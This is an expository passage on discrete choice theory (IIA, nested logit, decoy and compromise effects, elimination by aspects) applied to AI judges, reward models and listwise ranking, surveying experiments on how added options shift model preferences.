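Showing several answers at once requires no knowledge of the user. In the 60 to 40 population, showing *y*₁ and *y*₂ would please only the majority, while showing *y*₁ and *y*₃ would please everyone. An ordinary logit selects the two highest-scoring responses, even if they are paraphrases of each other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found a similar difference when they used their models to choose a two-item sushi menu. The logit chose fatty tuna and tuna, whereas the three-way probit included sea urchin, which many people dislike but appeals to those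 less keen on tuna.

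## Choices that depend on the other options shown

Nested logit, mixed logit and correlated probit all assume that a given chooser values a response the same whatever other options are shown. Under this assumption, a cat lover likes "cat" as much when "feline" is on offer, and IIA fails only because the two words compete for the same people. But seeing one option can change a chooser's opinion of another. If this makes an existing option more popular, no random utility model can represent it, because all such models satisfy regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another.

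### Similarity, attraction and compromise

In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. This contradicts the logit model, but nested logit and other random utility models can represent it.

The attraction effect, or decoy effect, can make an existing option more popular. Suppose annotators choose between a short answer and a longer, more detailed one. A researcher then adds a decoy that is longer than both, with a level of detail between the two. The detailed answer beats the decoy on both brevity and detail, while the short answer beats it only on brevity. Hardly anyone picks the decoy, but the detailed answer may gain from the comparison. If its share rises from 45 to 55 per cent, regularity fails and no random utility model fits the choices.

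A points rule shows how this could happen. Suppose annotators give an answer 0.6 points for each rival it beats on brevity and 0.4 points for each rival it beats on detail. With two answers, the short one leads by 0.6 to 0.4. When the decoy is added, the short answer beats it only on brevity, but the detailed answer beats it on both attributes and now leads by 1.4 to 1.2. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) derives the same kind of reversal from a more general model based on ranks.

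Adding a slightly worse copy of a response, such as one with a typing error, could take votes from the original (the similarity effect) or make the original look better and gain votes from other responses (the attraction effect). A developer cannot tell which effect is stronger without data.

In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular relative to another when a third option makes it the middle choice. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When another group was also offered an expensive camera, about half chose the mid-priced one and the rest split roughly evenly between the other two. The odds of choosing the mid-priced camera over the cheap one rose from 1:1 to about 2:1, which violates IIA. Kruis and colleagues also call this a violation of regularity, but that would require the mid-priced camera's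 share to rise, and it stayed at about half.

A random utility model could reproduce these rounded shares, but only if a quarter of buyers ranked the expensive camera first, the cheap one second and the mid-priced one last. That ranking would be odd if the cameras differed only in price and quality.

### Elimination by aspects

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a model of the similarity effect called elimination by aspects. In this model, each option is a set of features, or aspects, with different weights. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The chooser ignores aspects that all the remaining options share. The process repeats until one option is left.

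Suppose "dog" has a single aspect with a weight of 1. "Cat" and "feline" share an aspect with a weight of 1 − *u*, and each also has an aspect of its own with a weight of *u*. "Dog" and "cat" then have equal total weights, so people split evenly between them. When all three words are available,

P("dog") = 1 / (1 + (1 − *u*) + 2*u*) = 1 / (2 + *u*).

If "cat" and "feline" have nothing in common, *u* is 1 and "dog" gets a third of the choices, as in the logit model. If they are exact copies, *u* is 0 and "dog" still gets half. Elimination by aspects therefore predicts that a copy splits the original's share and leaves every other option's share unchanged. It is a random utility model, so it cannot produce an attraction effect that breaks regularity.

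### Judges that read the whole list

Developers get much of their preference data from AI judges. Unlike most reward models, a language model judge often takes the prompt and all the responses as a single input, then outputs a label such as A, B or C.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the last step in a language model's choice is exactly a logit model, because the model applies a softmax to its scores for the possible next tokens. For a fixed text, the odds between A and B depend only on their two scores. But adding a response changes the text, so the network recalculates every score. IIA holds across choice sets only if the difference between the scores of A and B stays the same.

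A longer list also changes where responses appear. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges' position bias grew with the number of candidate answers, and *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that language models picked early options more often as lists grew. Experiments on IIA therefore have to separate the effect of an added option from the effect of its position.

### The Jev study

The largest such experiment is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a pre-registered study from October 2026. The researchers made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The texts were banking queries, other user requests and news articles, and the options were labels for them.

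For each text, the researchers took the right label and the strongest wrong label, added a third, and measured the shift in the log-odds between the first two. They analysed the 647 texts for which Jev had given each of those two labels a probability of at least 5 per cent. Identical calls to Jev often return different probabilities, so the researchers subtracted the average squared difference between repeated calls from each squared shift. The table gives the remaining root-mean-square shifts in nats, the unit of natural log-odds. A positive average shift favours the right label.

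| Added label | Typical shift, banking queries | Typical shift, other requests | Average shift, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random, from the same list | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the right label | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 |

Every kind of added label had an effect larger than the random variation between calls, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. Adding a label similar to the wrong one mostly took probability from the wrong label, which is a similarity effect. An attraction effect would have had the opposite sign. This was only a rough test of attraction, because the added labels were not designed to be worse than one option in every respect. The paper leaves proper decoys and a test of regularity to future work.

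The results for unrelated labels already suggest that regularity fails. These labels received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability. Under regularity, adding them could not raise the probability of either original label and could lower their combined probability by no more than that 0.1 per cent, so their odds would barely move. But a shift of 0.20 nats changes odds of 60 to 40 to about 65 to 35 or 55 to 45, so one label must gain about five points. A mixture of several fixed orderings, like those that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models, could not produce such a gain.

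The paraphrase results look more like ordinary substitution. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the right label's average probability only from 0.656 to 0.640. The logit model predicts a drop to about 0.49, and elimination by aspects predicts no change. Elimination by aspects also predicts that an exact copy would take half of the wrong label's share, but the paraphrase took only about a third. A nested logit with λ at about 0.17 and a slightly lower score for the paraphrase than for the original wrong label would reproduce these averages.

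The shifts grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 nats for 4 options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. At 255 options, the padding also shifted preference away from the right label, and accuracy fell from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent. Padding with labels from the same list produced a smaller typical shift of 0.80 nats at 255 options.

The researchers also tried asking a separate yes/no question about each option as a remedy. Adding options then changed the ratio between two options' yes-probabilities by at most 0.02 nats. But choosing the option with the highest yes-probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than using the ordinary list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the list. Ties explain only a small part of this loss.

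Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, is an especially relevant comparison for reward models. Adding an option changed its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. But adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the log-odds of the right label against the two wrong versions combined by 0.56. The logit model predicts a fall of ln 2, or 0.69. Separate scoring kept the odds stable but made a near-duplicate count almost as a new competitor.

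These experiments tested one version of one model on classification, choosing the right answer from a set of short labels, rather than on preferences between responses. Researchers have begun to use models of this type as judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares eight of them with seven language-model judges on known biases, such as favouring longer answers.

### A replication and a test of six axioms

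In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) repeated the test in November 2026 on Laya, an open model that also returns a probability for each option. Part of Laya's network lets the internal representations of the options influence one another. The researchers started with the right label and one wrong label, then added other labels one at a time.

Each doubling of the number of options raised the score gap between the right label and the original wrong one by 0.24 to 2.07 nats, depending on the dataset and on whether the researchers had tuned the model. Under IIA, the gap would not change. These figures are not directly comparable with Jev's because they describe scores before Laya divides them by a constant, the temperature. The tuned model's temperature is 5, so its largest change in the final log-odds is about 0.41 nats. Khan and colleagues did not control how similar the added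 labels were, and they used synthetic texts that another model had labelled.

They also tested whether pairwise answers could predict answers to the whole list. Counting the right label as the winner if it beat every other label in pairwise comparisons predicted accuracy to within 4.7 points of the measured value. Combining the pairwise odds with the logit formula predicted probabilities much less accurately, with average errors of 9 to 23 points. Developers who only need the best option may therefore lose little by assuming IIA, but tuning with a KL penalty also uses the size of score differences.

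Buchanan and Foster tested twelve language models on choices between investments with different expected returns and risks. To test IIA, they added a third investment that was worse than both. They scored each model as 2/(1 + exp(*d*)), where *d* is the size of the shift in the log-odds of choosing one original investment over the other, so 1 means no change. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, or shifts of about 2.7 and 0.16 nats.

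Reflexivity, which requires equal treatment of two identical options, scored lower than IIA in 11 of the 12 models, so the results do not support their claim that IIA is the weakest of the six axioms they tested. Apart from a few lower scores on completeness and transitivity, the models did almost perfectly on the other four axioms, which include preferring an investment with a higher return and lower risk.

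The scores are also a poor guide to which model is most sensitive to the added option. The index uses log-odds, so a model that separates all investments sharply tends to have larger shifts. The three models that separated the investments least had three of the four highest IIA scores.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from an opinion survey in which regularity clearly fails. When asked how important family is in life, a language model gives "very important" 75 per cent and "not very important" 15 per cent. Adding "not at all important", which the model rarely chooses, changes these figures to 84 and 7 per cent, so the share of the most popular answer rises by nine points.

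### Experiments with full responses

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest available test in which AI judges choose between full responses. Eight language models, including different versions and sizes of the same model, answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Four AI judges then made 138,400 choices from sets of two or three answers.

The test compared two sets of three answers. Both sets included an answer from model A and one from an unrelated model B. The third answer came from a close relative of A in one set and from another unrelated model, about as strong as that relative, in the other. Under IIA, the odds of choosing B over A would be the same in both sets. If the answers from A and its relative were perfect substitutes and all answers were equally popular, the log-odds of choosing B over A would be ln 2, or 0.69, higher in the set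 with the relative.

The actual difference was 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.16. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the difference fell to 0.03, and the interval included zero. Part of the pooled effect may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts, which can make IIA appear to fail even if it holds on every prompt. However, two of the four judges still showed a clear effect of 0.12 in the within-prompt comparison. The answers were not paraphrases of one another, so the test may understate the effect of true near-duplicates.

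Claude Haiku 5.5 behaved differently when the related models were a larger and a smaller version of the same model. The best-fitting nested logit had a λ of 1.21, and the larger version's answers took votes from the unrelated model instead of from the smaller version. A λ above 1 does not by itself prove that regularity failed.

In an earlier experiment, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 judges rank UltraFeedback responses A, B and C, then A, B and D (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*). Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7.1 per cent of cases for the larger judge and 10.5 per cent for the smaller one. When C or D was listed first, the figures rose to 13.5 and 17.0 per cent. Tripathi and colleagues did not vary how similar C and D were to A and B. They also did not repeat queries, so it is unclear how many reversals were random.

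A judge that rates one answer at a time can also be affected by other answers it sees. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six AI judges rate the same answers with and without seeing a discussion of the question. The researchers had written the discussion from right and wrong answers and attributed it to six named people. With the discussion, some judges' ratings rose and others' fell, so no single adjustment could correct them all.

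These experiments did not include decoys. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found attraction effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, and strong signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4. No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding a deliberately inferior response makes another response more attractive to human or AI judges.

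Most of the evidence from people concerns similarity. Bakshi and colleagues analysed PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. People who rated one answer unusually highly also tended to rate answers from related models highly, as correlated utilities would predict. But in their choices, the similarity effect was clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

Chatbot Arena shows people only two answers at a time, but its votes can test the product rule. Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its 7,797 untied contests with Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models imply 60.3 per cent. Across 1.8 million votes, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicts, equivalent to a nested logit with λ = 0.73. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking of the models.

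Those results describe models averaged over many prompts, not responses to one prompt. Human choices between summaries are more directly relevant. Bakshi and colleagues found that, in these choices, the log-odds between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as large as predicted, though this effect was not clear in the training split alone.

### Scores that depend on the choice set

If the other options change how much people or AI judges like a response, a model can let its score depend on the choice set. The universal logit keeps the logit formula but replaces *r*(*y*) with *r*(*y*; *S*), the score of *y* in the choice set *S*. It can then fit any choice probabilities above zero, but without further restrictions it cannot predict choices from a set outside the data.

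The context-dependent model, which fitted the San Francisco travel data better than the ordinary logit, adds such a restriction:

*r*(*y*; *S*) = *v*(*y*) + Σ *e*(*y*, *z*),

where *v*(*y*) is the response's own score, *e*(*y*, *z*) is the effect of *z* on it, and the sum covers every other response *z* in *S*. If all three pet words have *v* = 0 and "cat" and "feline" each lower the other's score by ln 2, "dog" gets half of the choices and the other two get a quarter each. All three pairs still split evenly, so the model solves the original example. It can also represent attraction, by making *e* positive.

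Adding up the effects can overcorrect, though. If "kitty" joins the list and each of the three cat words lowers the scores of the other two by ln 2, each cat word has an exponentiated score of 1/4. "Dog" then gets 57 per cent, although its true share is still a half.

The best evidence for the model comes from Awadelkarim and colleagues' study of San Francisco kindergarten rankings. They trained it on one year's rankings and tested it on the next year's, and the largest improvements over the ordinary logit were in lower-ranked choices. Applying the model to text would require a rule that calculates *e* from the content of two responses, because most responses appear in only one query.

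Listwise judges also produce scores that depend on the other responses shown. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) proposes a reward model that reads all the responses together and outputs their order. One advantage of ranking responses together is consistency. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a judge evaluated the same eight responses to each of 500 prompts four times. The average variance of the rewards was 0.026 when the judge scored each response separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together. But this test kept each group of responses fixed, so it could not show how rewards change when the group changes.

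Rewards based on ranks depend on the group even if the judge's opinions never change. In *Voting with the Graph* (2025), a response with *p* others above it in a group of *G* gets a reward of

1 − 2*p*/(*G* − 1).

Each response's reward is its win rate within the group, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The second-best of four responses gets 0.33. If the group also contains four near-duplicates of the best response, all ranked above the second-best, the second-best response's reward falls to −0.43. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) acknowledges that scores from group ranking may be sensitive to which other responses are in the group, and that they lack an absolute scale.

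### No single reward to maximise

Tuning needs one reward per response, which a context-dependent model does not supply. Suppose a developer raises the own score of "dog" by 5 and also raises the effect of "dog" on every other option by 5. All the scores then go up by 5 in any set that contains "dog", and nothing changes in other sets. The model still predicts the same choices, so no amount of choice data can show which version is right. But a language model tuned on own scores would now strongly favour "dog". A penalty on large scores and effects would select one version, but only by convention.

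A developer could instead fix a standard choice set, such as a pair, and use the fitted model to predict how often people would choose each response from it. These predictions may form cycles, so the developer would still need a rule, such as the average win rate or a maximal lottery, to decide what the language model should write. The developer could also compare each response with the language model's latest output, but then the reward would change during tuning.

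Showing responses in pairs may also bring out differences that matter little to a user who sees only one. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the less preferred of two responses to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. This reversed about 35 per cent of AI judges' pairwise preferences, but only 9 per cent of the preferences implied by separate ratings. Separate ratings are closer to the user's situation, but less informative. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge that rated responses separately used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67 per cent of pairs. Asking the judge to compare the responses directly recovered much of the lost information.
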